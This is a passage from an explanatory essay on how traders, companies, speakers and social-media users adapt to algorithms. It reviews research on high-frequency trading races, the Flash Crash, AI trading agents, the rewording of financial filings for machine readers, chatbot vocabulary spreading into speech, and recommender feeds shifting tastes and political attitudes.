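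Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill then measured the cost of these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

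Each race is worth very little, but together they amount to roughly 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Market makers expect to lose some races and charge a wider spread to compensate, so even investors who don't know about the races help to pay for them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the market's cost of trading by 17 per cent. They also estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, though this extrapolates from nine weeks of London data from 2015.

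These costs don't mean investors were better off with the specialists, because programs also offered narrower spreads than people had. The race adds to the cost of trading, but trading still became cheaper overall. For each trading firm, its programs are a tool that it chose and can switch off. But MacKenzie compares the firms to the United States and the Soviet Union in the nuclear arms race, because none can stop spending on speed while its rivals continue. Together, the firms have created an environment that each of them has to operate in.

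People may also trade less with programs as the programs get faster. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, put people and trading programs in the same laboratory market and varied the programs' speed. When the programs were faster than any human, they traded with people less often than chance would predict. When the programs were slowed to roughly human speed, the two groups traded with each other more. The effect grew gradually with speed. The researchers are cautious about it because they had found a programming error that cast doubt on their own earlier experiments, and because some effects disappeared when they made the set-up more realistic.

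### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. Most of what we know about the next half-hour comes from two sources. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses trade-by-trade records from the futures market where the crash began.

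At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long it took. The sale took about twenty minutes, compared with more than five hours when the company had earlier sold the same number of contracts using a mixture of programs and manual trading.

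High-frequency firms and other short-term traders bought the first contracts. High-frequency traders rarely hold much for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, many of them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the company's program sell faster, although few long-term buyers had appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their total holdings by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

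The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When it resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise.

The crisis in individual shares came slightly later, and people's decisions mattered more in it. Many firms had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves. Their staff had to judge whether the prices were real or the data faulty, and how much more the firm could afford to lose. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads, some traded by hand, and some stopped trading. With so few serious bids and offers left, market orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. Astley recalls in *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's book, that Apple shares went from about $250 to $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices had recovered, and exchanges later cancelled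 more than 20,000 trades.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. They didn't start the fall or stop it. The fund company's program and the trading firms' programs each worked roughly as designed, but nobody had planned how they would interact.

The evidence is mixed on whether more human judgement would have helped. The mutual fund company's slower earlier sale supports the idea, as does Beunza and Millo's analysis, which suggests that the New York exchange's mixed design was more resilient. But some of the wildest prices in individual shares came about after people had decided to withdraw. Withdrawing was reasonable from each firm's point of view, but it left everyone else with an empty order book.

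At least one person, Navinder Sarao, was also trying to mislead the programs that day. Trading from his parents' house in west London, he used software to place large orders to sell futures and then cancel them before anyone could accept. This form of gaming, called spoofing, works because many programs treat the orders in the book as evidence of what people want to trade. Sarao pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

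### Does it matter whether people expect a program?

Records from real markets can't show how people would have traded without programs. In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) isolated part of the answer by keeping programs out and changing only what people believed.

In one experiment, six people traded shares with each other for fifteen one-minute rounds. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 24 units per round, so it was worth 360 units at the start and 24 less after every round. Everyone had a printed table of these values. Even so, prices in such experiments, which economists have run since the 1980s, usually rise well above what the shares are worth and then crash.

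Farjam and Kirchkamp compared two groups of twelve markets in which all the traders were human. Participants in one group knew that there was no trading program in their market, while those in the other knew only that there might be one. A third group of twelve markets did include a program, so the possibility was real. The experiment had 216 participants in total. To give them all a similar idea of what a program would do, the researchers showed them a word cloud made from earlier participants' descriptions of one.

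Bubbles were smaller when people thought a program might be trading. Compared with the average pattern across both groups, mispricing was about 25 per cent smaller in these markets and about 5 per cent larger in markets where people had ruled a program out. The difference is about 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 44. Prices also seemed to change less from one trade to the next, but the evidence for this was much weaker.

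The traders were adapting to a system that wasn't there, and Farjam and Kirchkamp can only speculate about why. People may get less excited when they think they are trading with a machine, as they do when they play computer games against one. Or they may expect a program to be rational and doubt that it will buy an overpriced share from them later. That doubt would make a bubble harder to sustain, because people who overpay for a share are usually hoping to sell it for even more.

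The participants were all men and mostly students in one German city. Other researchers have not found the same calming effect. In *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018) told people that they might encounter one kind of program, either a market maker or a spoofer. These people's first price forecasts were further from the shares' true value, their forecasts were more volatile, and they waited longer before placing an order.

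Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, ran sixteen all-human sessions and told participants in half of them that a program might be trading. The announcement made no significant difference, but prices in these markets were on average below the shares' true value, so there was no ordinary bubble for it to shrink. The three experiments also gave people different ideas of what the program might be like. Perhaps people trade more carefully if they imagine a program that calculates sensibly and more nervously if they imagine one that cheats, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

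### Who keeps the gains?

Experiments with real programs can show who profits from them. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) reports an experiment in which some traders valued the share more than others did, so the group as a whole gained if shares moved to those who valued them most. News about the share arrived during trading, and programs could react to it before any human. In some markets, a program took the place of one human trader who had a large stock of cash and shares.

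Human-only markets achieved 35 per cent of the possible gains. Markets with a program that posted bids and offers for others to accept (providing liquidity) achieved 60 per cent, but the program kept nearly all of the extra gain, and the average human trader earned about as much as in human-only markets. Markets with a program that accepted other people's orders (taking liquidity) achieved 43 per cent, which was not significantly different from 35. The average human earned less in these markets because, after news arrived, the program accepted people's out-of-date orders before they could cancel them.

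The liquidity-taking program earned 49 per cent more than the liquidity-providing one, so a firm seeking profit would choose it even though it did less for the market as a whole. Both programs made prices more accurate and less volatile. These are standard signs of a healthy market, so a regulator who looked only at them would have missed the loss to human traders.

In human-only markets, median earnings were 15 per cent higher for people who scored well on a test of careful thinking than for those who scored badly. With programs present, the gap was 6 per cent, because low scorers earned more and high scorers earned less. This may be because the programs took opportunities that the best human traders would otherwise have exploited. People who disliked robots made more mistakes when a program was in the market, and earned less than similar people did in human-only markets.

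In Angerer and colleagues' experimental markets, trading could only move money around, so any program's profit had to come from people. Participants could trade two shares whose true values always differed by a known amount, and the program profited whenever the gap between their prices didn't match that amount. The version that posted its own orders took the most money from people, but it was also the only one that brought prices closer to the shares' true values. Its profit was about 29 per cent of one trader's starting wealth, or roughly 3 per cent of starting wealth for each of the eight or nine people in the market.

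### When investors delegate the decisions

The programs in these experiments belonged to the researchers, whereas Asparouhova and colleagues gave programs to the participants. Students in Australia traded in a market prone to bubbles, and most groups could use simple robots as well as trade by hand. In some sessions they could stop a robot whenever they liked, and in others they had to let it run.

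The researchers expected fewer bubbles, because choosing a robot forces people to think ahead. But bubbles were as large and as frequent as in the all-manual sessions. In the early rounds, spreads were wider and sudden crashes and surges were more common. Robots took part in two thirds to four fifths of all transactions, and about 40 per cent of the robots people chose were the taking kind.

In the experiment, people who used robots earned no more on average than those who didn't, but those who used robots and also traded by hand did earn more. This contradicts the advice that Asparouhova and colleagues quote at the start of their article, from the trader E. P. Chan, that it is seldom a good idea to override a model manually. Chan was talking about real markets, where a frightened investor may well do worse than his model. The robots in the experiment were simple and couldn't adapt when prices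 behaved unexpectedly, so someone who kept watching had an advantage.

A robot of this kind follows a rule its owner picked. An AI agent, a system that acts towards a goal over many steps, can also decide what to buy and why. An investor who uses one delegates her judgement as well as the work of placing orders. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, included AI in its guidance for national supervisors, citing its growing use in algorithmic trading.

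Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested whether agents running on fourteen language models make the mistakes people make with money. In most of their markets, twenty copies of the same model spent twenty periods trading a share that was always worth 14 units. Each agent wrote down its plans, forecast future prices and then placed its orders.

The agents showed two well-known human habits. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen since purchase and keep those that have fallen, although the purchase price doesn't predict what a share will do next. The agents did this even after the researchers accounted for the agents' own forecasts. The other habit is extrapolation. After a price rise, the agents forecast further rises, and the latest rise affected their forecasts for ten periods ahead about five times as much as their forecasts for the current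 period. Ouyang and Sui think the models picked up these habits from text written by people.

The agents acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors, who often say they expect prices to rise and then do nothing about it. This makes the agents' wrong forecasts more expensive.

The size of the bubbles varied widely between models. The typical error was more than 10 units on a share worth 14 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, while prices were almost exactly right with DeepSeek V3. Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best available now, so the results are weak evidence of how large a bubble current agents would produce. This type of experiment is also a classic, so descriptions of it may have been in the models' training data.

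Ouyang and Sui also found that bubbles shrank when they added a prompt designed to suppress particular biases, and grew when a prompt encouraged the same biases. They suggest that regulators could require the first kind of prompt. But an investor might not know which instructions her agent has received, or when the company behind it replaces the model. Llama 3.3 70B, the successor to the model with the worst bubbles, priced the share almost perfectly. A software update could therefore have switched an investor's agent from chasing bubbles to ignoring them, even though her own views had not changed.

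## How do people write and speak when the audience is a machine?

A company listed on an American stock exchange has to publish regular financial reports, and it can't choose who reads them. Many of the readers are now programs that scan the reports for signals to buy or sell its shares. A manager who cares about the share price therefore has to consider how a program will interpret her words, even if her company doesn't use such programs.

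*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of how companies respond to a machine audience. It quotes Luke Ellis, an executive at the investment firm Man Group, who took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up on. He called it a game of cat and mouse.

### Counting the machine readers

The SEC logs every request for a filing on its website. Cao and colleagues counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day or was marked as a web crawler in the log. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 per cent of all downloads. Among investors, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds that trade by computer, made the most machine downloads.

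The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company would expect by averaging the machine downloads of its filings over the previous four quarters. Managers could learn roughly the same thing from the SEC's published logs or from their investors.

They then scored how easily a program could process each filing. A filing scored well if a program could separate the tables from the text, extract the numbers and find the column headings, and if it used standard characters and didn't rely on outside exhibits. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the study, gives the example of a table formatted so badly that a program can't recognize it as a table.

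Companies that expected more machine downloads published more readable filings. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are) in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in readability. Other downloads had no such link with readability, so a company's popularity alone doesn't explain the result. The link was weaker, at 0.04 standard deviations, when the researchers replaced expected machine downloads with the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs.

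Tidier tables help programs without changing what a company tells its investors, but a change in wording can affect what investors learn.

### The word list of 2011

A program can judge the tone of a report simply by counting the negative words. Researchers used to rely on a Harvard dictionary made for general English, but almost three quarters of the words it classes as negative, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a word list designed for financial documents, and it became the leading list for software.

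This gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some groups more than others. The new list changed which words would count against a company when a program read its report, but it didn't change what those words meant to human readers. If companies were writing for programs, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list, with no similar change in their use of words on the Harvard list.

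Until 2010, use of words from the new list and from Harvard's negative list followed parallel trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. After 2011, the trends diverged. A typical 10,000-word report contains about 160 words from the new list. For each standard deviation of extra machine downloads, companies cut roughly ten more of these words than they would have before 2011. Their use of Harvard's negative words didn't fall, and by one estimate rose slightly, perhaps because writers were replacing words on one list with words on the other.

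Companies also cut back on words that Loughran and McDonald had linked to lawsuits, uncertainty, or too much or too little confidence. Companies about to raise a lot of money avoided negative words more than others did, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. This would make sense if managers were weighing a better share price against the risk of being sued for misleading investors.

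### Did the list cause the change?

The timing is somewhat imprecise because Loughran and McDonald put their paper online in 2009, and a well-informed company could have reacted to it before 2011. But other researchers had cited it only ten times by then, compared with 243 times by 2013, so probably few companies knew about it at first.

A more serious problem is that many words on the new list refer to events. The words that companies cut most, by 10 to 35 per cent, included "restatement", "misstatement", "closure" and "restructuring". Companies had less such news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis. If those with many machine readers recovered faster, they would have used fewer of these words without trying to impress anybody. The Harvard list is an imperfect check for this because so many of its words have little to do with bad news. Cao and colleagues controlled for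 restatements, restructurings and the forced departure of chief executives, and the result held. These controls address the most obvious version of the objection, but they don't cover every kind of bad news.

The researchers also looked for the same pattern after a second event, Google's 2018 release of BERT. This language model takes account of word order and context, so replacing a few words is less likely to fool it. Compared with other companies, those whose investors had more access to AI skills then reduced the share of sentences that a financial version of BERT classed as negative. However, the data ended in 2019 and the researchers left out 2018, so they had only one year of reports from after the release.

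A third test used recordings of 43,462 conference calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts and investors. Software rated how positive and how excited the voices sounded. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, voices were 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after the researchers allowed for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. This test did not compare calls before and after a particular event, so it is weaker evidence about cause.

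Together, the tests make it likely that some companies changed their wording because of machine readers. The change was small on average, and the study can't show who made it or whether they consulted the list.

### Were investors misled?

If every company removes the words that programs score as negative, investors can no longer learn much from a report without them. A company that still writes "restructuring" when it is restructuring may also look worse than a rival that uses a softer word. Cao and colleagues found that the new list's negative words became less useful for predicting share returns after 2011. Companies' changes in wording could explain this, but so could investors trading on the published list until little profit was left.

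Some investors gained an advantage. When a company expected more machine downloads, the first trade in a profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a filing. Bid-ask spreads also widened by about a fifth of the median spread for each standard deviation increase in expected downloads, probably because market makers were protecting themselves against better-informed traders. The wider spreads raised costs for everyone else who traded in those minutes.

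Machine readers may also make managers more honest about their figures. *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Cao, Liang and Moon, 2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a company would have to correct its accounts, and found that this risk was 10 per cent lower for each standard deviation of extra machine readership. Actual misstatements also became less common, which suggests that managers were not just making their accounts look clean to a program. The researchers think their result differs from the earlier study's because figures are easier to verify than tone. A program might expose inflated sales by comparing them with the number of employees, but it cannot prove that a manager should have written "declining" instead of "challenging".

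Machine reading also seems to have made prices more informative. *Market Efficiency in the Age of Machine Learning* examined the reports companies file after important events, using power and cloud-computing outages to help isolate the effect of machine access. When machines read more of these reports, prices reflected the news better and drifted less afterwards. So investors as a group were probably better informed about the facts, even if companies described those facts in more flattering terms.

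### Writing for language models

Language models can summarise a whole report and answer questions about it, which a word count can't do. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article in Risk.net, describes investors turning to language models because executives have learned to talk optimistically for older sentiment software. Companies are already getting advice on how to write for the models. In April 2026 the filing-services firm DFIN published *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models*.

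There is much less evidence on how far companies have followed such advice. For *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting professor, had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions from the annual reports of 20 large companies. The scores for writing aimed at machines rose steadily between 2021 and 2024. But they were based on features such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone, which a cautious lawyer might also have introduced. Without a comparison between companies with many and few machine readers, the rise doesn't show whom the companies were writing for.

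Some companies may have responded to AI readers by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compares companies before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds, who are more likely to use AI, cut their voluntary forecasts by 19.8 per cent relative to other companies.

The paper explains this with a model in which an AI system sometimes invents information about a company that has stayed silent. Investors can't always tell invented forecasts from real ones, so they become less suspicious of silence and trust real forecasts less. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 about companies' forecasts 10,000 times, it often invented forecasts or missed real ones. Investors processed the forecasts that companies still issued faster, but the researchers found no significant overall gain in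 the information reflected in share prices. They accept that other explanations are possible, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

Companies also use AI to write. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, finds that AI-generated language was more positive but was associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used it less. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (2025), which is less encouraging, finds AI-like text in executives' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. It also finds that share prices responded less to the tone of AI-like text than to the tone of other text. Perhaps investors discount polished, optimistic language, but AI still helps chief executives who explain things badly.

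### From search results to AI answers

Website owners were writing for software long before most companies worried about doing so. Search engines rank pages partly by their words and the links to them, so owners put likely search terms in their headings and sought links from other sites. Some filled pages with repeated terms or bought links, and search companies changed their ranking rules in response. Owners usually wanted a place near the top of the search results, where a person would see the page and click on it.

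An AI-written answer may give a searcher what she needs without a click, so the owner of a web page now wants the AI system to use the page as a source and describe it favourably. Sellers have begun to treat product listings for shopping agents in the same way. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* calls this practice AI engine optimisation and describes its spread to company reports, which investor relations staff structure so that AI tools will extract the parts they want people to see.

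The article, based on a student project, examined how public attention varied with the language of 36 management discussions that four large American companies published over nine years. Reports with more AI-style language were associated with more Google searches about the company. They also attracted more discussion on Reddit at first, but within about six weeks the reports with less of this language had overtaken them. Readability made no difference to searches or Reddit discussion.

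Four companies are too few to separate the effect of wording from the effect of a good or bad year. The number of Google searches also reflects curiosity about a company, not whether an AI tool cited its report. To measure how wording affects citations, someone would have to reword a random selection of pages and ask an AI tool the same questions before and after.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

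Executives who avoid the word "restatement", website owners who rewrite their headings, and people who use coded language to get past moderation software usually do so deliberately and hope to gain from it. But people may also pick up a machine's way of speaking without noticing.

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences and found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in both. Some speakers may have read out notes that a chatbot had polished, so the increase in talks doesn't show that speakers had absorbed the words.

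In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying unscripted conversation. They trained software to recognise spontaneous speech from signs such as hesitations and corrections, and used it to select about 825,000 podcast episodes, the latest from April 2026. To find words that the chatbot uses more than people do, they had GPT models edit human-written texts and recorded which words became more common.

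They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They did this by combining words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided into a mixture whose use had closely followed that of "delve" before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the mixture predicted (95 per cent interval 22 to 63). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, though the education estimate was less certain, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

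Other words besides "delve" were affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The favoured words showed no such rise when the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot could have this effect. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 noticed the chatbot's pattern.

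The effect was about as large as when people talk to each other, so a chatbot may influence one speaker no differently than another person would. But a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people and can push them all towards the same words. The experiment ran for a single session, so it can't show how long the habit would last. The podcast speakers may have picked up "delve" from articles or other people instead of from a chatbot.

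Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data it was 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a general sample. By then newspapers and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it so as not to sound like a machine. Hearing the word less often might have returned people to their old habits, but it wouldn't explain why they said it less than before. Less well-known examples, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than predicted.

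## How do audiences adapt to recommender systems?

Someone scrolling through a video feed gives the recommender system new data about herself every few seconds, whereas a company publishes a financial report only a few times a year. If she knows she is providing this data, she may start choosing what to watch partly for its effect on the feed.

### How a feed learns

People rarely rate what they see, so a recommender system relies mostly on what they do. A click shows that a title attracted someone, though they may have regretted clicking. Watch time shows how long a video played, but the viewer may have disliked it or left the room. A follow is more deliberate, and its effect lasts longer because it adds the account's future posts to those the system can choose from.

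Each response can change the viewer's own recommendations almost immediately, and it slightly affects what similar people see.

Suppose a user comes across a cat video. Watching it is worth 3 to her and skipping it is worth 0. But she believes that if she watches, the app will replace five later videos with more cat videos, each worth 1 less to her than the video it replaces. She would gain 3 now but lose 5 later, so she skips the video even though she wants to see it.

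*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls users strategic if they consider how their response to one item will affect later recommendations. A naive user responds to each item as if the response had no such effect. Loan applicants who pay to raise their scores want a favourable decision whether or not they deserve it, but a strategic viewer usually wants the system to get her tastes right, and gives it one misleading signal to improve the overall result.

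### The music player experiment

On a real platform, behaviour and recommendations constantly affect each other, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the items or to the algorithm. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that picked songs at random, whatever the listener did. They varied only the explanations they gave participants. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

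The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service like Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group was told nothing new.

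People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most to the algorithm used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. The group without new information fell roughly halfway between. People who expected recommendations used about 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to give the algorithm more information. Participants over 35 also adapted, but relied less on quick skips than younger people did.

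People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which might explain why the participants who heard about likes used them more. It doesn't explain so well why the listening-time group used likes less, because the researchers hadn't mentioned likes to that group. These participants had probably assumed from experience that likes count, and used them less once they heard that something else counted more.

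The researchers found no strong evidence that the explanations had more effect on people who expected recommendations, even though these people had more reason to care how the algorithm learned. They suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm. It is also possible that people looking forward to recommendations were simply more interested in the task.

If many users behave like this, a company can easily misread its own tests. Likes may rise under a new algorithm because users dislike its recommendations and are using likes to correct them, yet engineers would normally count the rise as a success. Lucas's objection to economic models applies here, because data from one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another.

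### How people train their feeds

Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life or hide things from them. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its results varied widely over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the first figure.

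Some participants try to help the algorithm. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another leaves a playlist from one genre running for a day or two to get more music like it. Others withhold feedback. One listener doesn't "like" some songs they enjoy because they may not care for the artist's other songs.

Several participants try to keep activity that doesn't reflect their tastes out of their records. They open links in private browsing mode, keep separate YouTube accounts, or worry when a friend with different tastes wants to look up a song on their phone. One YouTube user deliberately misleads the algorithm by liking videos they dislike and leaving the room while other videos play, so that it can't pigeonhole them. They use their subscriptions to find what they want to watch.

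These habits take little effort, but they are adaptations to a system whose rules people have to guess. The experiment can't show whether the habits work, because the songs were random. Cen and colleagues also leave open whether users who strategise get better recommendations.

### Can a feed change what people want?

The viewer who skips the cat video changes her behavior but still knows what she likes. Reverse adaptation, in Winner's sense, would require her tastes to change too. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes how this could happen without anyone intending it.

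A system that maximises engagement over a long period can find items that better suit a person's tastes, or it can show her items that gradually make her tastes easier to satisfy. Someone who starts out with broad interests and ends up caring mainly about one political feud may click more reliably than before. If the system is scored only on engagement, gains from either method count equally. A system that predicts only the next click gains less from changing people's tastes, but repeated retraining might still push those tastes in the same direction.

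Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users. In one set of results, an unrestricted recommender scored 7.49 when they judged its choices by users' current tastes, but −0.08 when they used the tastes users had started with. A second recommender, which they penalised for shifting users' tastes, scored 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by initial ones. A company that looked only at how well recommendations suited users' current tastes would therefore choose the unrestricted one.

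But people's tastes change anyway, and someone who discovers opera through a recommender may be glad of it. The researchers therefore also judged the choices by the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. On this measure, the unrestricted recommender scored −1.09 and the penalised one scored 4.57. Random recommendations are a reasonable baseline, but nobody's tastes develop free of outside influence, so choosing any baseline means judging which influences are acceptable.

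The simulation shows that a recommender could gain by changing its users, but only research on real people can show whether this happens. People click on things they don't want, so that research needs more than click counts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their usual feed and from one that showed the newest posts first. The usual feed contained more angry posts attacking the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, though they should have if the feed had fully reshaped their tastes. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers.

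### Switching the ranking off

Most large field experiments have measured political attitudes rather than tastes. Academics worked with Meta to run some of the biggest on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

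*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) found that cutting what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their attitudes. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have also found little evidence that algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that changing a feed for a few months will change its users' politics. The Meta researchers warned that their results might have differed outside a polarised election campaign or with another ranking system. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, mocks this caveat as saying that a different experiment might have had different results. He has a point, but the caveat also applies to experiments that do find effects.

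### Switching the ranking on

The Meta experiment took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed, which was the default.

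Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, and it seemed to come from Republicans and independents.

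The ranked feed had no significant effect on which party people supported, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes, which matches the result from Meta.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this difference. The ranked feed showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. By the end of the study, 11.7 per cent of people who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who hadn't.

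A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these new follows would still affect what they saw if they switched back. A browser extension recorded both versions of some participants' feeds. The chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never moved. Long-time users of the ranked feed who switched it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

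This makes it plausible that the ranking's effects last after someone switches it off, but nobody in the study switched the ranking on and then off again. The evidence instead comes from two different groups, and those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics. Still, people who choose their own settings may react differently to what they see. A better test would switch the ranking on for a random group and then off again for half of them.

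If the explanation is right, a legal right to an unpersonalised feed would protect new users better than existing ones, because existing users would keep the accounts they already follow. But following a new account doesn't prove that someone's tastes have changed, since they may have found one they would always have liked.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment targeted one kind of post, whereas replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

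All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends carried on as usual and creators kept making the same posts. Felton (2026) points out that trials in which individuals quit social media have the same limitation, because critics are mainly worried about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar argument about polarisation across a whole society. A null result from such a trial therefore can't rule out a society-wide effect, but it isn't evidence of one either.

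### Quitting alone and quitting together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure the difference between leaving a platform by yourself and leaving it along with everyone else in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Economists usually value a free app by finding out how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. This method assumes that everyone else keeps using the app, so the amount can include compensation for being left out.

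Suppose a student values a world without Instagram at $0, using Instagram along with everyone else at −$10, and being the only one without it at −$60. She would need to be paid $50 to quit alone, which makes Instagram look valuable, but she would pay $10 for it to disappear. This situation is called a product market trap.

In 2023, researchers asked American college students for the minimum payment they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would make a random offer and that a student could take part only if the offer was above her stated minimum. Naming a higher minimum could not raise her payment, but it could make her miss an offer she would have been glad to accept.

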